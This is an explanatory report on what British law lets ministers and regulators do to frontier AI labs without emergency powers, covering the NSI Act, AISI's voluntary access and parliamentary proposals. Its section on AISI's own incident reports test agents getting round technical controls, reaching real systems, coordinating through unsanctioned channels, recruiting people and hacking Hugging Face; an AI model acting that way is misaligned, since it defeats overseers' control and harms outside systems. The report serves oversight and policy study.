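# What British Law Can Do to AI Labs Without Emergency Powers

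## Which AI labs operate in Britain, and what powers are in question?

Britain has no statute for licensing, pausing or halting the development of an artificial intelligence system. Its ministers and regulators do have various powers that affect the companies developing these systems, though the powers were mostly written for other purposes. These companies, usually called labs, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A lab makes a model in a training run, a computation that can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The run produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. "Compute" usually means the chips and the data centres that house them.

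The powers come from several laws. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (the NSI Act) lets ministers screen takeovers and purchases of sensitive assets. The Communications Act 2003 and the Electricity Act 1989 let ministers give directions in the telecoms and power industries. A direction is a legally binding instruction to a named person or class of persons. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop using personal data in a particular way. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to cut an online service off from British users, and the competition regulator can set conduct rules for the most powerful digital firms. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Cyber Bill), which was still before Parliament on 6 December 2026, may add more powers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government,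 works by agreement with the labs and has no statutory powers.

In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI promised to use "every power at our disposal" and to legislate where necessary (Narayan, 2026).

### The boundary with emergency powers

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives the British government its broadest powers. It allows the King in Council to make emergency regulations, or a senior minister to make them when waiting for the Council would cause serious delay. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They can ban movement to or from a place, set aside existing statutes, and authorise officials to requisition or destroy property.

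Section 21 sets three conditions:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it.
3. The need is urgent, because existing legislation might not be effective enough or would risk serious delay.

Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or one of its regions, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare means only death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of money, food, water, energy, fuel, communications, transport or health services. The event can happen abroad.

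An AI agent that was disabling hospital systems would plausibly meet this test, but a training run that ministers merely feared would be a much harder case. Ministers could argue that the run is already a "situation" that "threatens" serious damage, since the Act does not require the damage to have begun. A lab would answer that an unfinished model threatens nothing yet, and that a forecast of what it might do is not enough to show that an emergency is about to occur. No court has had to decide the point. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament in October, said that officials were still developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm.

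The Act also limits what ministers can do once the threshold is met. Emergency regulations must be proportionate. They lapse after 30 days at most, and within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Any offence they create can carry no more than three months in prison. Governments have been reluctant to use Part 2, and during the Covid-19 pandemic ministers relied on public health law and a new Act instead.

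Powers that ministers can use without an emergency have no such threshold and often no expiry date. A minister can use them while people still disagree about the danger, which for AI development may be the only time when stopping is useful. But each of these powers has a narrow purpose. The third condition also requires a minister who wants emergency regulations to be satisfied that existing law is too slow or too weak, so the minister has to know what existing law can do.

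### The labs and their British companies

Google DeepMind has the largest frontier AI operation in Britain. Google bought the London company in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023. By February 2026, DeepMind employed about 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*.

The British company behind the DeepMind name is DeepMind Technologies Limited. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, it took in £1,325 million that year by selling research and development to other companies in the group, and its tangible assets came to £176,000. Other Alphabet companies employ its whole workforce, as Alphabet also states on its website in DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*. Its immediate owner is another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited. Above that are Google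 LLC and finally Alphabet Inc., both American.

The likeliest owner of the Gemini models' weights is an American company in the group, probably Google LLC, though this is an inference because the contracts that would settle it are not public. The British company, DeepMind Technologies, earns a fee with a margin on top for contract research, and its accounts treat control of the service as passing to the customer. A business on those terms normally assigns the results to whoever is paying. The company's balance sheet is weaker evidence. It shows intangible assets of only £1.2 million, but the company writes off research costs as it incurs them, so a model it built itself would not appear there.

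Day-to-day control of DeepMind has also moved to California, at least formally. Nolan (2026) reported in *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* that Demis Hassabis gave up the chief executive's title in August 2026 to become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, which he runs from Mountain View, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was shifting away from London. Google disputed that and said Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in the London office. Where DeepMind's leaders work matters legally because a British court can compel a person in London far more easily than one in California.

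OpenAI's arrangements look similar on a smaller scale. Its British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £117.8 million on research, which it charges to its parent, according to company accounts reported in Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). By April 2026 OpenAI had about 200 people in London, many of them in sales, policy and customer support, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. City AM had counted only about 30 researchers there two months earlier. But OpenAI's chief research officer credited London staff with a key role in its coding tool Codex and in GPT-5.2, according to ITPro's *'A huge vote of confidence'*. OpenAI's new London office has room for 544 people.

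Anthropic had more than 200 people in London in April 2026, around 60 of them AI safety researchers, and was taking office space for 800, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). Anthropic is an American company, and there is no public sign that a British company holds any rights in its Claude models.

Microsoft has had a research laboratory in Cambridge since 1997 and opened an AI hub in London in 2024. Meta has offices in King's Cross. Neither company publishes how many of its British staff work on frontier models. Meta's licence for its Llama models names the American parent, Meta Platforms, Inc., as the licensor for users in Britain.

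The main British-founded AI companies mostly work on something narrower than general-purpose models. Synthesia makes AI video presenters, Wayve makes driving software and ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind spun out, looks for new drugs, and Nscale builds data centres. Several are valuable. *Nscale and ElevenLabs power £41bn AI boom as Britain cements unicorn crown* (Koopman, 2026) put the combined worth of Britain's billion-dollar AI start-ups at £41 billion in June. None of these five trains a general-purpose model at the frontier, so although they are the companies most exposed to British law, they are also the least likely to build the models that worry ministers.

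### Where training happens

Labs rarely disclose where they carried out a particular training run. Google wrote in its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini that it had trained the largest version across several data centres, but did not name them. The best public substitute for this information is a map of who has computers large enough to train such models.

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a list of AI computing sites. It measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI chip since 2023) that would supply the same computing power. Its June 2026 table links seventeen sites to Google DeepMind, all in the United States, including those in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Lancaster, Ohio. OpenAI's and Anthropic's sites are also nearly all American, though OpenAI has one under construction in the United Arab Emirates. The table lists no British sites.

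Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that its data covered only 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. The data generally leave out sites planned for less than about 100 megawatts, which would exclude most British ones. Even a large site may be used only to answer users' requests, not to train models.

DeepMind's energy use also indicates that its heavy computation happens outside its London offices. The British company reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours in 2024, including heating, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI sites have capacities above 1,000 megawatts. DeepMind's figure would not cover data centres run by other Google companies, and Google opened one at Waltham Cross, north of London, in 2025. Google has not disclosed whether any part of a training run uses that site.

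Britain's total compute is small by frontier standards. The table compares the two most relevant British machines with three American sites. The American figures are Epoch AI's estimates and projections.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | 1,100,000 | Projected for July |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 760,000 | Estimated for late May |
| Pryor North, Oklahoma (Google) | 310,000 | Estimated for mid-May |
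| Loughton, Essex (Nscale) | about 110,000 | Planned, at full size |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol (public supercomputer) | about 5,400 | Operating |

The Loughton figure is a rough conversion. Data Center Map's *Nscale Loughton* lists a planned 50-megawatt site, expandable to 90, with space for up to 45,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, each with perhaps two and a half times the computing power of an H100. Even if Nscale fills the site, Loughton would have about a tenth of the computing power projected for Colossus 2.

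The picture is much the same in megawatts. Britain had 1.59 gigawatts of data centre capacity in operation by Computer Weekly's count, with hardly any sites above 100 megawatts. That includes data centres that host websites and bank records, and no official figure separates out the AI share. Actual consumption is lower. *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020–2024* (Shah, 2026) puts it at 4.5 terawatt-hours for 2024, or about half a gigawatt on average, based on matching electricity meters to data centres and excluding companies' in-house facilities. By comparison, the 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts between them.

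This could change, because the government wants at least 6 gigawatts of "AI-capable" capacity by 2030, about three times what Britain had when it set the target, according to RCR Wireless' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030*. But OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its main British data centre project, in April 2026 because of energy costs and regulatory hurdles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees*. British data centre companies can also build abroad. The only site in Epoch AI's table from Nscale, a British company, is at Sines in Portugal, where Microsoft is the user.

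### Reach on paper and reach in practice

Most of what a minister might want to stop therefore happens abroad, under the control of a foreign company. This creates two separate legal problems, which people often treat as one.

One question is whether a British law applies abroad, which lawyers call its extraterritorial reach. Parliament can legislate for the whole world. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings used to say that it could make smoking in the streets of Paris an offence. But judges presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless its wording or purpose shows otherwise. In 2021 the Supreme Court applied that presumption to KBR, an American engineering group whose British subsidiary the Serious Fraud Office was investigating. Investigators had served a notice on the American parent, demanding documents that it held abroad, and the court ruled that the statute did not allow this.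 Like KBR's British subsidiary, DeepMind and OpenAI's British arm have American parents.

The other problem is enforcement. Even if the statute plainly covers a data centre in Ohio, British officials cannot go there and switch it off. International law bars one state from exercising force on another's territory without consent, a rule that the Permanent Court of International Justice laid down in the *Lotus* case of 1927. American courts will not normally collect a foreign government's fines either. Narayan made a similar point about domestic law in the October speech, saying that Parliament's first factory laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate in 1833.

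A state can act on what is within its borders, which for AI labs means people, assets and access to the market. Britain has the most leverage over the people. The labs have a few thousand researchers, engineers and managers in Britain, and a court can order them to do or stop doing things and imprison them for contempt if they disobey. But a lab can move work to colleagues in other countries, and staff can move too.

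The labs own less in Britain than their fame suggests. DeepMind Technologies had £687 million of assets at the end of 2024, but no data centres full of chips that could be seized. All but about £1 million of the total was debtors, broadly money that others owed it.

Market access means the right to sell to British customers. Britain can withdraw it without foreign help, and threatening to do so gives it some leverage over companies that want British revenue. But a lab that loses its British customers can carry on training models.

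The United States is in a different position because it has the parent companies and most of the chips. *Trump ban on AI access to foreign users* (Alencar, 2026) reported that Anthropic withdrew its newest model in June 2026 after an American order that cited national security. British customers lost access along with everyone else. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials put the chance of a British exemption at zero. Access returned on 1 July, when the US government allowed it.

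### Four questions to ask of every power

British law has no single test for whether a power can stop a lab, but four questions cover most of the differences between powers.

A minister must use a statutory discretion to promote the purposes of the Act that grants it, as courts have held since *Padfield*, a 1968 House of Lords case about milk prices. A minister who used a data protection or competition power because an AI model might be dangerous would risk a legal challenge on this ground. National security is a broader purpose than most, and judges give ministers more discretion over it.

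Some powers let a minister or regulator give orders only to a telecoms provider, an electricity company or the buyer of a business, and an AI lab may be none of these. If a lab does qualify, it matters which company in its group receives the order. DeepMind Technologies Limited, for example, employs none of its own researchers and probably does not own the model.

Speed matters because a training run may finish in a couple of months. Many regulatory powers bind a company only after an investigation, a provisional decision and time for the company to respond, and an appeal can suspend the result. A power that takes a year to use will come too late for a model already in training, though it may still shape the next one.

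If a lab refuses to comply, sanctions range from fines and court injunctions to prison for named individuals. Fines are the most common sanction and possibly the weakest against these companies. Google LLC has promised in writing to support DeepMind Technologies financially for at least a year at a time, so one of the richest groups in the world could weigh a fine on the British company against the value of the model. An injunction is harder to treat as a cost of doing business, provided that someone within the court's reach has the authority to carry it out.

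## Can the AI Security Institute compel a lab?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot compel a lab to do anything. It is a team of civil servants, and no Act of Parliament created it or gave it functions. Its website still describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists under that name. The minister for AI now sits in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, appeared with officials from both when MPs took evidence in October 2026, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Which department AISI belongs to makes little legal difference. Ministers can move it, rename it (it was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) or close it without new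 legislation.

At common law, ministers can hire people, sign agreements, buy computers and ask questions without a statute, much as a private person can. AISI runs on those powers and on money that Parliament votes. But ministers need a statute to force anyone to answer. The courts settled that in *Entick v Carrington* (1765), when they held that the king's messengers had trespassed by searching a writer's house with only a minister's warrant.

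AISI can test a model that is already on sale, as any customer can, and it can download models whose weights the developers have published. Before release, it depends on the lab's cooperation because it cannot demand the model, the training records or an interview with the engineers. If its testers found something alarming a week before a launch, they could tell the lab and ministers, but the lab could launch anyway and AISI could not fine it.

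No general rule stops a government body such as AISI from publishing its opinion of a product. But a lab that hands over an unreleased model will normally want confidentiality terms first, and even without a contract, English law protects information given in confidence. The lab could ask a court for an injunction to stop publication. AISI has no statutory right to publish, and it would have to argue that the public interest outweighed the duty of confidence.

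AISI also answers to ministers. In November 2026 its directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI published the letter because Burnham asked it to, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

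### Access by agreement

The labs have reasons to cooperate. AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public supercomputers, and it can draw on what the intelligence agencies know about weapons and hacking. A lab that cooperates gets expert testing and the goodwill of a government that might otherwise regulate.

AISI's access to models was patchy at first. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading labs agreed that governments should be able to test models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not let AISI do so. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had tested two models before launch, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of the memoranda is legally binding.

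According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament in 2026 that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including with Anthropic over its Mythos model. "Engaged" could mean anything from weeks of testing to a briefing call, and no public register shows which models AISI saw, for how long, or with which safeguards removed. AISI's published findings are useful but do not settle this. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a September statement to Parliament, cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, but AISI could have got much of that result from models already on sale.

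The arrangement also depends on Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 2026 Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, and then reversed the request. The article gives no dates for the request and no indication of whether any lab complied. A lab that complied would not have broken British law.

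Labs can also limit what outside testers publish. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne did not name the evaluator. Burnham replied that he was talking to the labs directly and that some of them were asking for intervention. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript.

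### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

The best-known dispute about a voluntary promise in Britain concerns Google DeepMind. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those thresholds. They also promised to tell the public how they were doing this, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets, and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part.

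Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model, but within days anyone could use it for free. It published a short model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later, and a fuller report at the end of April. In August, 60 MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, to Demis Hassabis. They accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments by publishing safety information late and by failing to make clear whether government bodies such as AISI had tested the model. Google DeepMind told Time magazine that it was honouring the commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous safety checks, including by AISI.

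Google has a respectable case based on the wording of the commitments, which set no deadline for publication and do not define when an experimental version counts as deployed. They also refer to sharing sensitive details with companies' "home governments", which for Google means the American one. The signatories have the stronger case on the commitments' purpose, because a safety report cannot help people decide whether to use a model if it arrives after they have started. Google's statement also did not make clear whether AISI had the model before 25 March or only afterwards, and AISI, which presumably knew, had no duty to say.

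Nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The commitments name no adjudicator and carry no penalty, so the dispute ended with a letter and a press statement.

### AISI's own incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that, during tests, AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. According to Narayan's September statement, agents across the incidents got round technical controls, reached real systems they were not meant to, and set up unintended channels to coordinate with other agents. Some tried to get people to act for them in the real world. In the statement, Narayan said that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, but not which of these things happened there.

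AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings. It then began to restrict internet access further, monitor tests in real time and strengthen the isolated environments in which it runs models. AISI's job includes studying how to control AI agents, yet Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

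AISI and the labs disclosed their incidents though no specific law required them to. They would have to report a breach of personal data to the data protection regulator, but British law has no general duty to report that an AI agent has escaped a test. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), concerned a July incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

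### The promise of binding rules

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the aim but announced no bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate the following year to make the labs' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body.

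None of that happened. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, later told a committee that the government had reportedly delayed consulting on the bill until the next year. The witness added that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In July 2025 an MP asked the government whether it planned to give AISI statutory powers. A junior minister replied in a written answer, *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This avoids the question, since a model in training is not yet in use.

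Members of both Houses pressed for action. In a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, the MP Iqbal Mohamed complained that Britain audits people's work but has no comparable way to enforce rules on automated services that do the same work (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the Lords in June 2026, one peer said that Britain already had the legislative capability and knowledge to act (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

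When Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he let Narayan attend Cabinet, but the policy on legislation stayed much the same. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan gave two reasons at Labour's conference shortly afterwards for not wanting "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control), and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain.

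The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said the minister was overstating English law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but this normally leads to a civil claim by the copyright owner, not a ban. The argument also doesn't cover training done outside Britain. When Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

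The point about data centres correctly explains why labs train elsewhere, but it does not address the models they then bring to Britain or the London staff who help build them.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a different reason on 6 December, telling the BBC that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed an AI law (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he rejected mandatory independent testing on the same ground, pointing out that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. This is the most serious of the ministerial arguments, because a lab could choose to withhold its models from British customers rather than comply. But staying unregulated does not guarantee access either. The American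 order of June 2026 cut British customers off from Anthropic's newest model even though Britain had no frontier AI law.

### What two parliamentary committees recommended

Byrne's committee published its findings on 18 November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety:

1. No definition of which harms and risks are acceptable.
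2. No statutory power to get access to models.
3. No independent check on labs' safety claims.
4. Too little control over training, containment, and labs' own use of models before release.
5. No requirement to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Too few safeguards for releases that no one can reverse, as when a lab publishes a model's weights.
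9. Inadequate liability and compensation.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

On model access, the committee concluded that AISI's work has so far depended on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talent. Cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anything will happen when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

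The committee calls the seventh gap the "power to stop", but defines it as a missing power over deployment and deals with training under the fourth gap. A ban on deployment takes effect after the model has been trained. By then the lab can be using it internally, perhaps to help build the next one, and someone can steal or leak the weights. A minister who wanted to stop a dangerous model from being built would also need a power over training.

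The committee suggested a combination of measures rather than a single statute: targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It acknowledged that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

Select committees normally expect a government reply within two months, so a formal response was not yet due on 6 December. On 30 November, Burnham took up some of the committee's themes in four principles for a "Manchester Compact" that he wants the G20 countries to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The principles include rapid reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts who might work inside the labs. Byrne said the principles echoed the committee's report. But Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent and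 offered them AISI's help, and six days later Reynolds rejected mandatory testing.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, had already gone further in one respect. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. The committee was mainly concerned with harm from AI already in use, such as sexualised deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places, but its complaint about developers also bears on the labs. It found that large technology companies can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, although those businesses are often less able to spot or prevent the harm. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations,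 including due diligence duties for developers themselves.

The government's two-month deadline to respond passed in mid-November, and no published reply had surfaced by early December. Reynolds's interview suggests ministers will not accept the central recommendation soon.

### The Superintelligence Bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, presented a much stricter bill to Parliament in September. The campaign group ControlAI had published a draft in May, which may differ from Sobel's version. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system, which it defines as one that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

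A prosecutor might struggle to show that a lab meant to build superintelligence, so the draft also covers steps towards it. It lists four "precursor skills", including the ability to break into computer systems without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. According to AISI's figures, frontier models have been improving at cyber tasks every few months, so much ordinary frontier development could fall within the offence. Another clause would outlaw automated AI research, in which AI systems choose or shape the direction of AI development without a person approving each main stage.

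Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A court would have to order the relevant weights forfeited and, in most cases, destroyed. The draft would also require ministers to regulate compute and would allow them to make major suppliers keep customer registers.

The main offence includes facilitating development, so on one reading it would catch a researcher in London who designed part of a Google training run in Nebraska or Ohio, even though the stated aim is to prevent development within the United Kingdom. The drafting needs work, because the clause that sets the penalty for ignoring safety precautions refers to a subsection about ministers reviewing their own assessment instead of to the offence.

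*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government said a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Backbench bills rarely become law without government support. Separate proposals connected with the Cyber Bill cover data centre shutdowns and AI agents.

### Should AISI become a regulator?

Supporters of statutory powers can accept that AISI has done well without them. They worry about a case that has not clearly arisen yet, in which AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the lab, with a launch date and competitors to think about, disagrees. At present the lab decides. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risks society accepts. Voluntary testing also burdens only the labs that cooperate. AISI's own directors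 think the stakes are rising, and told Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Opponents of giving AISI legal powers over labs worry most that labs would cooperate less. AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to how labs develop their models, and that it supports their decisions about safety. Today, a lab that shows AISI an embarrassing test result does so to get help. If AISI could use that result to fine the company or block a launch, the lab's lawyers would probably want to see it first, and AISI might get only what the statute required. Outsiders can't measure how much access AISI would lose, because the details of its current access are mostly secret.

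Britain's system for investigating air accidents may offer a way round this. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel evidence, and obstructing its inspectors is an offence, but its job is to find causes, not to assign blame. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates the airlines. Parliament could likewise give AISI a right to see models and records while leaving penalties and release decisions to a minister or another regulator. The fear of losing candour is a good argument against making AISI the enforcer but a weaker one against giving it a right of access, though labs would still worry about what AISI passed on.

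Splitting the roles would also deal with a conflict of interest. AISI runs risky tests of its own, and one of them went wrong in 2026. As a regulator, it would enforce containment rules that it had to follow itself. It also does research with the labs and might later have to judge the products of that research.

Staffing is a practical difficulty under any design. AISI set itself up to work like a start-up, and several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its website listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist in mid-2026, but by October he was giving evidence to MPs as co-founder of another organisation, Resolution. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool, perhaps taking staff from AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that a frontier AI bill is justified only alongside more money for existing regulators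 and a plan to fill known gaps in the law.

Parliament could require any company selling a frontier model in Britain, including a foreign lab, to let AISI test it first, and could ban sales if the company refused. That would give AISI some leverage over American labs, at the risk Reynolds described. The EU and California have both put legal duties on frontier developers, and the labs still do business in both. But the EU is a far larger market than Britain and several of the labs are based in California, so neither case shows what a lab would do if Britain acted alone. A rule based on sales would also not cover a model that a lab kept for its own use. And if Washington again told American labs not to share unreleased models, a British testing law would conflict with that instruction, and Washington has more power over those labs than Britain does.

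Google DeepMind is partly an exception because so many of its people work in London. A statutory information power could require them, and the group's British companies, to hand over test results and documents they hold. Given the Supreme Court's ruling in the KBR case, the power would reach records held by Google LLC in California only if Parliament said so expressly. Even then, Google could refuse to send them, and Britain would have to decide what to do to Google's British business.

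## Which deals involving AI labs can ministers call in?

Under the NSI Act, ministers can compel an AI lab to do things that AISI can only request, but only in connection with a deal. The Act applies when someone gains control of a company or an asset, which is called a trigger event. A minister can then issue a call-in notice, which opens a national security assessment. After the assessment, the minister can make a final order that blocks, unwinds or sets conditions on the deal. The Investment Security Unit in the Cabinet Office runs the process.

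To call in a deal under section 1 of the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a minister must reasonably suspect that a trigger event has taken place, or is in progress or contemplation, and that it has created or may create a risk to national security. The Act doesn't define "national security", so a minister could treat a dangerous AI model as a national security threat. But the risk has to come from the change of control. If a lab was as dangerous before the deal as after it, ministers have a weak case for calling the deal in.

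### Gaining control of a company

The Act covers companies, partnerships, trusts and almost any other kind of organisation, all of which it calls qualifying entities. A "person" who gains control of one can be a human being or another company. Section 8 lists four ways of doing it, each of which starts with acquiring some right or interest in the entity:

1. The person's shareholding rises from 25% or less to more than 25%, from 50% or less to more than 50%, or from less than 75% to 75% or more.
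2. The person's share of the voting rights crosses one of those same lines.
3. The person acquires votes that can pass or block any class of resolution governing the entity's affairs.
4. The person becomes able "materially to influence" the entity's policy.

An investor who goes from 25% to 26% of the shares crosses a threshold, but one who goes from 26% to 49% does not. There are no further thresholds above 75%.

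Material influence is a much vaguer test than the percentage thresholds. The government's policy statement on call-ins, *National Security and Investment Act 2021: Statement for the purposes of section 3* (2024), gives the example of an investor who holds less than 25% of an energy supplier but can appoint a director to its board. A company that supplied much of an AI lab's money and compute and had a seat on its board might well qualify. An investor who already has material influence can increase that influence without triggering the Act again, until they cross a percentage threshold or gain enough votes to control a resolution.

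### Gaining control of code, data or weights

Qualifying assets include land, movable objects, and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. The Act gives trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software as examples. It does not mention model weights, but the list is only illustrative, and weights would qualify as information with economic value because labs spend heavily to produce them. Training data would qualify for the same reason.

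A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, or direct how others use it, to a greater extent than before. A licence to run a model can be enough, even if the owner also licenses it to others.

Read literally, this covers a huge number of ordinary transactions, including most business software licences. The main exemption is for individuals who acquire something for purposes outside their work. The main limit on the power over assets is therefore the need for a national security risk. The policy statement indicates that ministers will mainly look at assets connected with sensitive technologies and at land on or near sensitive sites.

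### The link to Britain

A foreign company is a qualifying entity if it carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there. Google LLC, OpenAI and Anthropic all easily qualify.

Ministers can call in a deal for information such as code or weights only if someone uses it in connection with activities in the UK or with supplying people there. The same rule applies to land and objects abroad, while land and objects in Britain need no further link. The weights of a Claude model on an American server probably qualify, because Anthropic uses them to serve British customers. An unreleased model is a harder case because it has no customers, so the link would have to come from something like researchers in London working on it.

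A deal between two American companies can therefore trigger the Act. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of the new for-profit company and had rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032. Depending on what Microsoft had held before, this could have been a trigger event for the company, the models or both. There is no public sign that British ministers looked at it. Under the policy statement, they consider how strongly a foreign company or asset is connected to the UK and how far people in the UK rely on it.

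### Notifying a deal and calling it in

Buyers have to notify the government of some deals before completing them, but ministers can call in a deal whether or not they were notified of it.

The duty to notify applies only to acquisitions of companies and other entities in which the buyer crosses one of the percentage thresholds or gains enough votes to pass or block resolutions. Under the Act's Notifiable Acquisition Regulations, which date from 2021, the target must also carry on a listed activity in the UK in one of 17 sensitive areas of the economy. Once officials accept a notice, ministers have 30 working days to call the deal in or clear it. A deal that needed approval but went ahead without it is void, and the buyer may face penalties.

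Nobody has to notify the government about gaining material influence over a company, or about buying or licensing an asset. A company can notify voluntarily, which starts the same 30-day review period, and some do so to be sure that ministers won't intervene later.

That certainty is worth having because ministers can give only one call-in notice for each trigger event. If they assess and clear an investment in a lab in 2026, and the lab builds something alarming in 2028, they can't reopen the 2026 deal unless someone gave them false or misleading information that materially affected the decision.

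When deciding whether to call in a deal, ministers consider what the target does or could do, who the buyer is, and how much control the buyer gets. In an invented example in the policy statement, a British investor buys 49% of a British AI start-up. The investor has no known hostile ties, but the technology is sensitive and it is unclear who ultimately owns the investor's fund, so ministers might call the deal in.

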